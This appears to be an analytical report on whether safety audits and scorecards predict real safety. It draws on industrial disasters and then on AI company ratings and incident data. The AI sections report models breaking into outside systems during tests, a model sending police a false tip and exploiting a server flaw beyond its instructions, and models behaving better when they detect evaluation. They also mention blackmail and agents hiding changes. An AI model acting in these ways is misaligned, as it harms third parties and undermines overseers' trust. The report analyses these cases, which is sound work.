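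The main analysis used accidents from the year before each audit, so it does not show that the ratings predicted later accidents. But it suggests that the answers contained useful information that the overall rating did not capture. With only the basic facts about each firm, the equation explained 24% of the variation in deaths and injuries. Adding the answers raised this to 45%.

### Workers' answers and managers' answers

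Inspectors in the trucking study questioned managers. In a study of mines, the Government of Ontario questioned people at every level, from workers to senior managers. It grouped the questions by subject and compared the answers with the number of injuries that needed medical aid.

| Subject | Questions | Put to workers | Link with injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the work | 8 | 3 | Good |
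| Safety information | 6 | 1 | Reasonable |
| Taking initiative | 26 | 3 | None |
| Demonstrating leadership | 39 | 2 | None |
| Running the responsibility system | 45 | 2 | None |
| Accountability | 8 | 0 | None |

The groups with the largest share of questions for workers were most closely linked to injuries. Managers tended to give similar, favourable answers whatever their mine's record, possibly because they knew which answers were correct. Workers' answers varied more between mines, usually in line with the injury figures. Workers can also see whether a policy has changed anything underground.

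The pattern has exceptions. Safety information had only one question for workers, while four questions about responsibility between workers and their immediate supervisors showed no link. More workers than managers answered each question, which makes the workers' averages steadier. Workers who had recently seen a colleague hurt may also have answered more negatively, in which case the injuries affected the answers rather than the reverse.

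### Which scores track which outcomes

| Study | Score | Outcome | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedlund | NOSA stars | Deaths and disabling injuries | Fewer disabling injuries at four stars or more; unclear for deaths | Company size; voluntary audits; injuries affect stars |
| Eisner and Leger | Mine safety stars | Deaths and injuries | No detectable link | Too few mines; most had high ratings |
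| *Developing leading indicators* | Ontario audit score | Later compensation claims | No established prediction | Not every injury leads to a claim |
| Moses and Savage | Trucking audit | Accidents in the previous year | Worst group had most deaths and injuries | Past accidents; paperwork |
| Government of Ontario | Mine questionnaire | Medical-aid injuries | Closer link where workers answered more questions | Injuries may affect answers |

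The strongest result in favour of ratings concerns disabling injuries at South African factories, though the size of the companies that joined the scheme could explain part of it. The evidence on deaths is weaker, partly because deaths are rare and partly because the best result depends on how NOSA defined its top award.

Low ratings were also more informative than high ones. In the NOSA and trucking results, the clearest differences were between the worst-rated companies and everyone else, while companies in the middle often did as well as those at the top. A regulator could reasonably use such ratings to decide whom to inspect first, but they are much weaker evidence that a company with five stars is safer than one with four.

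## Major accidents at organisations that had passed their audits

Comparing scores with accident rates can show that a rating fails to track safety, but it rarely shows why. Official inquiries into single accidents are more useful for finding the reason, because investigators can demand documents and question witnesses about what an earlier assessment covered.

### Longford, 1998

Esso's gas plant at Longford was the main supplier of natural gas to Melbourne. On the morning of 25 September 1998, the pumps that circulated warm oil through its oldest unit stopped. Without the oil, a heat exchanger cooled to about −48 °C, and its steel became brittle. About four hours later, hot oil reached the cold metal and the exchanger broke open. Two workers died and eight were injured. According to AIDR's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*, the loss of gas affected an estimated 1.4 million households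 and 89,000 businesses.

Esso ran the plant under an 11-part safety management system that specialists regarded as world class. About six months before the explosion, an external team assessed how well Esso was using the system and concluded that the company had applied it successfully.

The Royal Commission that investigated the explosion found otherwise. The unit's operating manual had no instructions for starting up, shutting down or responding to a loss of oil flow, and it gave no safe temperatures for the heat exchanger that broke. Training had not covered these subjects either. The staff at the scene had more than 200 years of combined experience at Longford, but none of them recognised the danger. The commission concluded that the assessment team's method must have been flawed. Esso disputed some of the commission's findings.

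Esso had also never carried out a full hazard study of the unit. In such a study, engineers go through a plant asking what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature dropped. Esso had completed studies of its two newer gas plants and its crude oil plant by the end of 1995. It planned one for this unit, its oldest, and budgeted for it every year from 1995 to 1998, but never carried it out. An assessor who asked to see the finished study for each unit would have noticed that one was missing.

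### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, found a deep cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water. The lining did not break, so this was a near miss.

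In 2004, the US Government Accountability Office found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had consistently assessed the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer while the corrosion was probably under way. The regulator changed its rating system during that period. Its indicators included unplanned shutdowns, the availability of safety equipment and coolant leaks, but the leak at this plant stayed well below the permitted rate.

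The regulator's inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and air filters clogged with it. They did not know these could be signs of a serious problem, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have known. Other staff told the Accountability Office that they would not have acted on the reports anyway, so the rating might have stayed the same even if the inspectors had reported everything they saw.

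FirstEnergy had also given the regulator false information about its inspections of the lid. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid overflowed and caught fire, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Three workers had died in accidents at the refinery in 2004, although its injury rate that year was the lowest in its history, at about a third of the industry average, according to the US Chemical Safety Board.

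BP had also audited its refineries. An independent panel chaired by the former US Secretary of State James Baker reviewed those audits. Allford's *The process safety audit* quotes the panel's conclusion that they had mainly checked whether BP had the management systems the law required. The panel saw no sign that BP had used the audits to find out whether those systems made the refineries as safe as the company wanted.

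But the Chemical Safety Board also found that managers had received repeated warnings since 2002 about ageing equipment and the effects of budget cuts. BP had unfavourable evidence about the refinery but paid more attention to its injury rate, so Texas City is a weaker example of a misleading audit than Longford.

### How the warnings were lost

At Longford and Texas City, assessors gave too much weight to the existence of a management system. British regulators found the same problem after a fuel depot at Buncefield burned in 2005. Allford reports that auditors there had checked whether a system was in place but not whether anyone used it or whether it was effective. In maturity terms, they had not tested its operating effectiveness.

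Injury rates misled managers in a different way. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out in a conference talk that Esso measured safety by its rate of lost-time injuries and did extraordinarily well on it (Hopkins, 2003). Most lost-time injuries come from falls, strains and cuts. A plant can prevent many of these with handrails and gloves, which don't stop a tower from overflowing. An injury rate can therefore measure everyday safety accurately and still give almost no information about the risk of explosions.

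Sometimes an assessment finds the problem and nobody fixes it. A 1994 risk assessment at Longford found that staff had no quick way to cut off the fuel feeding a fire in the oldest unit. Esso apparently took no action, and the 1998 fire burned for more than two days. Allford (2014) calls timely follow-up the most problematic part of safety auditing. A plant like Longford could receive an accurate maturity score without becoming any safer.

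Allford cites a warning that one sign of ineffective auditing is that senior managers hear a softened version of bad news. This need not involve dishonesty. In IChemE's *The Long View on Longford*, a process safety specialist observes that disturbing details usually disappear when people summarise information for their superiors. A single maturity score is an extreme form of summary, so a board that sees only the score is especially likely to miss those details.

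The last problem is that people get used to warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* after studying why NASA had not reacted to growing evidence of danger in the space shuttle. Hopkins described how Longford's operators routinely ran the plant with alarms sounding, until the alarms no longer meant much to them. On 28 August 1998, four weeks before the explosion, the same unit had lost its oil flow. The Royal Commission found that staff had not reported the incident and nobody had investigated it. Operators who had come to see such events as normal could honestly have told an auditor that nothing unusual had happened lately.

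### What 44 accident reports say about audits

Three cases cannot show which of these problems is common. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, looked at 44 reports on major accidents. They collected the investigators' counterfactual statements, meaning claims about what an audit could have done but did not do, and sorted them into nine kinds of failure in four groups:

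- Auditors misjudged how important a threat was.
- Known problems got worse without a timely response.
- People were confused about the purpose and scope of the audit.
- Auditors paid too little attention to critical hazards, often because they concentrated on paperwork.

The fourth group includes audits that "fail silently", meaning that the auditors miss a threat while praising the organisation's performance. The Longford assessment is a clear example. Such an audit is worse than no audit if managers stop looking for threats because of it.

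The study shows what investigators think went wrong, but not that a better audit would have prevented the accidents, because nobody can observe what would have happened with a different auditor.

*Audit masquerade*, a study of audits by the same researchers, argues that audits provide comfort instead of treating serious safety problems. The study examined 327 corrective actions, the changes that auditors tell an organisation to make. Discussing the results on the podcast The Safety of Work, Hutchinson described only a weak connection between the audits and improvements in physical safety. *Twice as likely to die* (Wassenaar, 2024) cites this study, among others, to support the point that generic audit criteria can lead to corrective actions that miss an organisation's actual problems.

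Correcting a document can still matter for safety. An earlier version of Longford's operating instructions told operators to isolate part of the unit if the oil flow stopped, and doing so would have prevented the explosion. Esso removed that step when it standardised its procedures. Restoring it would have counted as a paperwork fix, so the share of corrective actions that concern documents is only a rough guide to how useful an audit was.

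### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, call a safety activity *probatively blind* if it gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. The term applies to a particular audit or test on a particular occasion, so the same method can be informative at one plant and probatively blind at another.

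If an audit would pass 95% of safe plants and 90% of dangerous ones, a manager who was 50% confident that a plant was safe should be only about 51% confident after it passes. If the manager becomes 90% confident, the audit has been probatively blind, meaning that it raised confidence far more than the evidence justified. This can happen even if the auditors followed their procedure perfectly.

Rae and Alexander looked for examples of blind activities in four well-documented cases: battery failures on the Boeing 787, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and four deaths in an Australian home insulation programme. They counted an activity as blind if it took place, people expected it to reveal something about safety, it concerned a cause of the accident, and it left decision-makers' beliefs unchanged. They excluded activities that nobody carried out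 and warnings that people believed but did not act on effectively.

They did not study Longford or Texas City, but these distinctions are useful there too. Nobody carried out the hazard study at Longford. The warnings at Texas City may have changed managers' beliefs without leading to enough action. Of the assessments described above, the external review at Longford fits the definition best.

In the Boeing case, several approvals relied on one weak test. The battery maker, GS Yuasa, drove a nail through one cell to see whether a short circuit would spread to the others. It concluded from this single documented test that the short circuit would not spread, although the test did not use the final battery design or the highest operating temperature. Thales, which designed the power subsystem, relied on GS Yuasa's figures in its own analysis, Boeing relied on Thales, and the US aviation regulator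 reviewed Boeing's work without noticing the problem. Two batteries failed within the aircraft's first 52,000 flight hours. The four organisations had in effect approved the same test, so their agreement added little evidence. The same could happen if several raters of an AI company relied on one internal report.

On Deepwater Horizon, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding. The pressure in the drill pipe rose when it should have stayed at zero, a sign that the cement might have failed. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect" that nobody had heard of before, then accepted a reading from a different pipe as a pass. In the insulation programme, officials discussed workers' training and safety early on but left them out of the final risk register, so the organisation finished the assessment less aware of a danger than when it started.

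Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that make blindness more likely:

- People already believe strongly that the system is safe.
- The aim has shifted from safety to compliance.
- Success means finding no problems.
- Managers want certainty and closure.
- The assessors lack the necessary skills or information.
- Safety staff work apart from designers and operators.
- The organisation would find it hard to respond to bad news.

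They present these as cautious hypotheses and say that the conditions are common in organisations that work with dangerous systems. The conditions are therefore a reason to examine an audit more closely, but not much use for predicting which organisation will have an accident.

### Reasoning backwards from accidents

All of these inquiries followed an accident or a near miss. They leave out the plants that passed an audit and then ran safely for decades, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a good score is followed by an accident.

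Suppose auditors pass 900 out of 1,000 plants. Over the next decade, 1% of the plants that passed have a major accident, compared with 5% of those that failed. That makes nine accidents at plants that passed and five at plants that failed, so almost two-thirds of the accidents happened at plants that passed, even though those plants were one-fifth as likely to have one. The disasters that the Leon Commission cited at South African mines with high star ratings have the same weakness as evidence, because accidents at highly rated mines don't by themselves show whether those mines had a lower accident rate than others.

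Hindsight also makes a warning look more obvious to investigators than it was beforehand, because they know which of a plant's many alarms, overdue repairs and odd readings mattered. The Royal Commission thought it inconceivable that a hazard study would have missed factors behind the Longford explosion. It may have been right, but Rae and Alexander note that hazard analyses miss hazards and that results vary with who performs them. Dekker (2002) recommends that investigators reconstruct why people's actions made sense to them at the time.

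The wording of an accident report can affect which solutions readers propose, as Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) found in *Accident Report Interpretation* when they presented a report in three ways. This is a difficulty for Hutchinson and colleagues' study of 44 reports, which depends on how investigators wrote about audits, and for Rae and Alexander, who took the causal claims in accident reports at face value.

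Some of the evidence is much less exposed to hindsight. Before the explosion, Esso's budgets listed the hazard study, and any assessor could have seen the gaps in the operating manual. Other evidence, including the 327 corrective actions, does not start from an accident. In the Norwegian case study *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, Bjelle and Sydnes found that companies managed safety largely through the experience of the people doing the work, while auditors concentrated on formal documents. Researchers have therefore observed this emphasis on paperwork outside disaster investigations too.

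The cases show that a favourable assessment does not guarantee safety. They also show specific ways an assessment can miss a danger, and an auditor can check for each of them. Finding out how common these failures are would take research on ordinary operations. Rae and Alexander propose counting how often safety activities lead to significant changes in a design or in how people work. If ten audits in a row have changed nothing, the plant may be very safe or the auditors may be unable to find its problems, and the audit results alone cannot show which.

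## Whether scores track safety at AI companies

No published study appears to have tested the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, or any other scorecard of AI companies, against what later happened at the companies it rated. The index covers only nine companies, so a link between scores and later outcomes would be hard to detect. Researchers who tested ratings in older industries had larger samples. Moses and Savage studied more than 13,000 trucking firms, and Hedlund studied 234 manufacturers.

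### Nine companies and no catastrophe

Suppose a researcher has a safety score and a measure of harm for each of *n* companies, and calculates the correlation *r* between them. The usual test of significance converts *r* into a statistic called *t*:

t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

With nine companies, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level (*t* beyond about ±2.36). If the true correlation between scores and harm were −0.5, a regulator would find the scores quite useful, but a study of nine companies would detect the link only a little more than a quarter of the time. A study would need about 29 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

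The test assumes that the relationship is roughly a straight line, that no single company dominates the result, and that the companies are independent. AI companies copy each other's policies and hire each other's staff, so nine of them may provide less information than nine unrelated firms would. Adding more years of data helps less than it seems to, because a company usually changes little from one year to the next.

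Errors in the measurements weaken the correlation further:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome measure)

If the score had a reliability of 0.8 and the harm measure had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.5, which is too weak to reach statistical significance.

Catastrophes are the outcome that people worry about most, and a correlation with them can't be calculated at all if no company has had one. Nine companies observed for three years make 27 company-years. If each company has the same constant yearly rate of catastrophe, the chance of seeing none is:

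chance of none = e^(−27 × rate)

If each company had a yearly catastrophe rate of about 11%, the chance of three years without a catastrophe at any of the nine would be 5%. The record is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about 11% per company. At that rate, there would be about a 63% chance each year of at least one catastrophe among the nine. The 11% is an upper limit, not an estimate, because we would also expect three years without a catastrophe if the true rate were one in a million.

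Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 company-years, or 33 years with nine companies. The calculation also assumes that the companies' risks are independent and that everyone would recognise a catastrophe. Its least plausible assumption is a constant rate, because three years without a catastrophe from weaker models provide little evidence about the next year with stronger ones.

### Recorded incidents

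Smaller failures are common enough to count. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), the Stanford AI Index recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that usage is rising substantially faster than incidents, so incidents per use may have fallen. Its incident count is rough and mixes actual harms with lawsuits and with misuse that companies stopped.

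*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that the main public databases draw mostly on news and trade media. A mistake by a famous chatbot is more likely to make the news than the same mistake by an obscure one, so the counts partly measure how much press coverage each company gets.

Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents studied in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). The paper matched these incidents to the financial filings that the companies involved had made before and after them. US securities law requires these filings to describe risks that matter to investors. For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after. The filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but only 2% of those involving damage to public information, democratic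 processes or the distribution of power.

This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing AI companies' own risk documents against outcomes. It shows whether a company mentioned a kind of harm, which could take only one general sentence, but not whether companies that disclosed more had fewer incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite cybersecurity research that found companies' risk disclosures were associated with later breaches. That link weakened after 2011, when official guidance led companies to disclose the risk even if they weren't particularly exposed to it.

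### Why the more careful company can look worse

An incident reaches the public record only if somebody notices it and somebody discloses it:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose two companies notice all their incidents. Company A has 10 and discloses 80% of them, while Company B has 20 and discloses 20%. The public sees 8 incidents at A and 4 at B, so A appears twice as bad although it had half as many. Dividing by the disclosure rates would recover the true figures, but outsiders don't know those rates. If they know only that B discloses between 10% and 100% of its incidents, B could have had anywhere from 4 to 40.

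More data would not fix this, because the bias is correlated with the score. Companies earn governance points for monitoring and openness, and both increase the number of reported incidents. If A scored 70 and B scored 40, a study of reported incidents would find that better governance goes with more failures.

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, according to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. These four companies also ranked highest in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, which stopped collecting evidence before any of the disclosures. If rank were unrelated to disclosed break-ins, the chance that the four affected companies would be the top four of nine would be 1 in 126, or about 0.8%. A naive researcher could conclude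 that a high score predicts break-ins.

A better explanation is that these companies build very capable models, test them for hacking ability and have sometimes admitted problems. The 0.8% figure also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the pattern being tested was already visible in the events a journalist had selected.

The break-ins came to light in different ways. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion a week before OpenAI attributed it to its own models. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it found its cases by reviewing its past test transcripts, and it encouraged other laboratories to do the same. KTVU reports that Google disclosed three break-ins from May only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. A company could therefore have no break-ins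 on record because it never reviewed its transcripts and its victims never noticed.

Reporting laws only partly solve the problem. According to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026), only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted incident reporting rules specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025. Under the EU rules, reports on serious incidents go to the authorities and not to the public. Wei and Heim also warn that the prospect of a fine can deter voluntary reporting.

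### Security, misuse and safety tests

The most important outcome for a company's own security is whether anyone has stolen its models or broken into its systems. Thefts are probably rare, and a careful thief leaves few traces, so a company may honestly report none and be wrong. Break-ins by a company's own models are a different outcome, and they are also hard to count. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four of Anthropic's cases occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. An analyst could count this as four failures or one.

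Resistance to misuse is easier to compare, because a tester can send the same harmful requests to every company's models and record how often they help. But the result depends heavily on the setting. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 more open to misuse, including small steps towards chemical weapons, when they operated a computer through its graphical interface. A test that used only typed questions could have missed this. The reporting problem applies here too, because Anthropic found and published the weakness itself.

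In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic ran the same set of tests on four OpenAI models and two of its own. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters around their models because the filters would have interfered with the tests. This made the comparison between models cleaner, but it left out safeguards that a governance score should credit. Two companies are also too few to show whether governance scores correlate with test results.

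A model may behave differently in tests than in real use. CyberScoop's *Anthropic touts safety, security improvements in Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported that the model behaved better when it recognised that it was being evaluated. Developers can also fix the failures that a known test looks for while others remain. Anthropic reported substantial progress on an older test in which models resorted to blackmail, but the same research describes newer failures, such as an AI agent altering records or hiding a change to a program. A yearly comparison therefore needs some tests that stay the same and some that developers haven't seen.

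### Whether companies keep their promises

Beginning in 2023, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

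The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

As with other scorecards, a company may score zero because it disclosed too little, even if it kept its promise. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some commitments were also vaguely worded, and some hardly applied to signatories that mostly don't develop their own models. The 53% is therefore the share of indicators with enough public evidence, and the share of promises kept could be higher.

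These results, the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's scores all rely largely on what companies publish, so a company that publishes a lot would do well on all three. A strong correlation between these results and either of the other two might show only that some companies consistently disclose more than others.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that 12 had done so and six had not, including Mistral, which came last in the Summer 2026 index. Publishing a framework doesn't show that a company follows it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside checks on this remain limited. California can now fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, so official findings may eventually provide better evidence, though it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

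### Three companies' conduct beside their scores

Anthropic ranks first in both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's study. On 9 October 2026, the company reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In one case, staff had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to finish the calculation.

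These events count against Anthropic's safeguards. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the July tip "unacceptable". But the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the department had marked the tip as spam and did not know where it came from until Anthropic contacted it. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, and it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If Anthropic had not searched its own records, the incident would probably never have appeared in any outcome data.

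In November, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said the company wanted time to improve security and alignment and was not reacting to a particular incident. He called six weeks substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had by then weakened its written pledge to pause, so its conduct was more cautious than its policy required.

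The company still chose the delay itself, and outsiders had no rule for predicting it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that earlier slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and serious preventative controls.

OpenAI, second in both scorecards, dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in early October. Korbak was its main technical contact with METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said he was told, with no details and nothing in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. Wang warned in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that remaining staff would learn not to raise concerns or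 work closely with outside safety groups.

OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the company's statement, which refers to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers published. OpenAI also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

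Outsiders can't settle this without the investigation file. In late September, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers raised concerns. Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but in November OpenAI announced a new agreement with it. An assessor would learn little from OpenAI's whistleblowing policy about whether staff now feel able to disagree. The assessor would need to interview them in confidence.

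xAI is a clearer case. Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a document describing how a model performed in tests, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. An earlier draft of the framework had also set specific danger thresholds, which Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded. The final version removed those thresholds in August.

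SaferAI gave xAI's framework 16%, close to the median of 18%. For identifying risks, xAI scored 22%, the same as Google DeepMind. SaferAI took each framework at face value, so xAI's missing model card could not lower its score. The AI Safety Index, which covers conduct as well as policy, gave xAI a failing grade in 2026. That grade fits the company's record better, but this is weak evidence that the index predicts conduct, because reviewers could consider that record when grading.

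These three cases are well known because something went wrong or caused an argument. Nobody has collected records of ordinary decisions at all nine companies, such as how often each one delayed a release after a bad test result. Without those records, readers can easily find a case that supports the trust or distrust they already have in a scorecard.

### When safeguards improve and danger grows faster

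Even a perfect record of incidents could make good governance look useless. The number of harmful events depends on how many dangerous situations a company's models create and how many of them its safeguards stop:

harmful events = dangerous situations × (1 − share stopped)

In the invented example below, a leading developer improves its safeguards from the first year to the second, but its models also become more capable and more widely used.

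| Case | Dangerous situations | Share stopped | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer, year 1 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Leading developer, year 2 | 400 | 90% | 40 |
| Leading developer, year 2, with its old safeguards | 400 | 80% | 80 |
| Small developer, year 2 | 50 | 50% | 25 |

The leading developer's governance has improved, and its better safeguards prevent 40 harmful events in the second year. The company still poses twice as much danger to the public as before, and it causes more harm than the small developer, whose safeguards are much worse. The harm falls only if the share of situations that get past the safeguards shrinks faster than the number of situations grows.

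Real companies may be in this position. According to WPXI, METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the work. Faster progress gives the people who design and test safeguards less time for each step, though it doesn't translate directly into more danger.

Companies with more capable models also tend to score higher on governance. In Wang and colleagues' study, the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A fair test would compare companies with similarly capable models, or adjust for capability statistically. With nine companies, adjusting for one extra factor raises the correlation needed for significance from about 0.67 to 0.71.

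### The case for publishing scores anyway

A scorecard can be useful whether or not its scores correlate with safety. It can identify a missing safeguard, which can matter even if nobody has measured how much harm it would prevent. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies scored above 10% on commitments to look for entirely new kinds of risk, a serious gap in a field where new abilities appear quickly. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of senior executives, and a regulator or journalist can ask the company to clarify this.

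Scorecards also make it harder for a company to call a safeguard impractical when a competitor has already promised it. However, Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers build in many of the safety controls themselves. Mistral has an interest in saying so, but to compare companies fairly, an assessor still has to decide which safeguards a developer is responsible for.

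Bad grades also put pressure on companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies and that more than half of them now answer it. This is the publisher's own view, and answering a survey takes little effort.

Amodei has described a related pressure from recruits. When they choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then often become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this idea but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to please Anthropic. The essay also makes a more serious objection, that even the best company's standards are woefully inadequate. If so, getting every company to copy the leader would raise scores across the industry but still leave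 the public in danger.

Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that publicity can change outcomes as well as paperwork. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on US mines, where fewer workers got hurt once mining companies had to include safety records in their reports to investors. They also cite a case in which AI providers narrowed differences in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those differences public. In both cases the public learned about specific safety failings or errors, not a governance grade, so they support publishing outcomes more directly than they support publishing scores.

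## How organisations raise a score without becoming safer

A company under pressure from a bad grade can become safer, or it can look for an easier way to raise the grade. Raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure is called *gaming*. Gaming doesn't require lying. A safety team that stops testing for a month to tidy its files for an audit is gaming the score, even if the files are accurate.

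### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. Each country chose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

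In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's law*, describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 article that McIntyre (2000) lists as a discussion of audit in British universities.

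Suppose well-run AI companies usually keep a log of safety incidents and badly run ones usually don't. An assessor notices this and starts giving points for a log. If customers then choose suppliers by their scores, the badly run companies will start logs too, and having one will no longer show which companies are well run.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes a similar observation that the psychologist Donald Campbell made in the 1970s. Campbell's law is that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

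The two parts of Campbell's law, corruption of the measure and distortion of the work being measured, have different consequences for safety. If a company only inflates its score, it misleads people but is no more dangerous than before. Moving its best testers into audit preparation does make it more dangerous, because they have less time to test.

### Four ways a score and safety come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into four kinds. The first, which they call *regressional* and consider unavoidable, can occur without cheating. Any imperfect score contains some error, so a buyer who picks the highest score is likely to pick one that error has inflated. This is regression to the mean, which also moves extreme scores closer to the average at the next audit.

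An *extremal* failure happens when a relationship holds in the usual range but not outside it. For example, among companies with 10 to 50 written safety procedures, those with more may be safer. But a company that writes 2,000 to get the top score may be less safe, because nobody can find the right one in an emergency.

In a *causal* failure, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the score and safety. Careful managers tend to keep complete records and run thorough tests, so the two go together. If a regulator gives every company software that fills in the records automatically, record-keeping improves but testing stays the same.

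The fourth kind, *adversarial*, involves a second party with its own goals, which here is the company. The company knows how the assessor will score it, so it can cause any of the other failures on purpose.

How much harm this does depends partly on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as the goal plus an error:

M = G + ξ

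The paper finds only a weak form of Goodhart's law if the errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. If very large errors are common enough, it finds that a higher score goes with a worse result among the top scores.

For example, suppose nine honest developers have true safety levels spread evenly from 40 to 70, and their scores match those levels exactly. A tenth has a true level of 30 but has learnt to add 50 points to its score. With 80 points it comes first, although it is the least safe of the ten. Adding this developer lowers the correlation between score and safety from 1 to 0.2.

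### When the score counts only some of the work

Honest effort can also lower safety while raising a score. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs that combine several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. An employer may therefore do better to pay a flat wage than to reward only what is easy to measure.

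Adding more measures may not help. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) conclude from the model that measures that leave out important parts of the job will not prevent significant distortion, whether they are few and good or many and poor.

Suppose a developer has 100 staff-days to divide between paperwork that auditors score and testing that they don't. A day of paperwork adds 1 point to the score and 0.2 to safety. A day of testing adds nothing to the score and 1 to safety. With *p* days of paperwork:

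score = p

safety = 0.2p + (100 − p)

| Paperwork days | Testing days | Score | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
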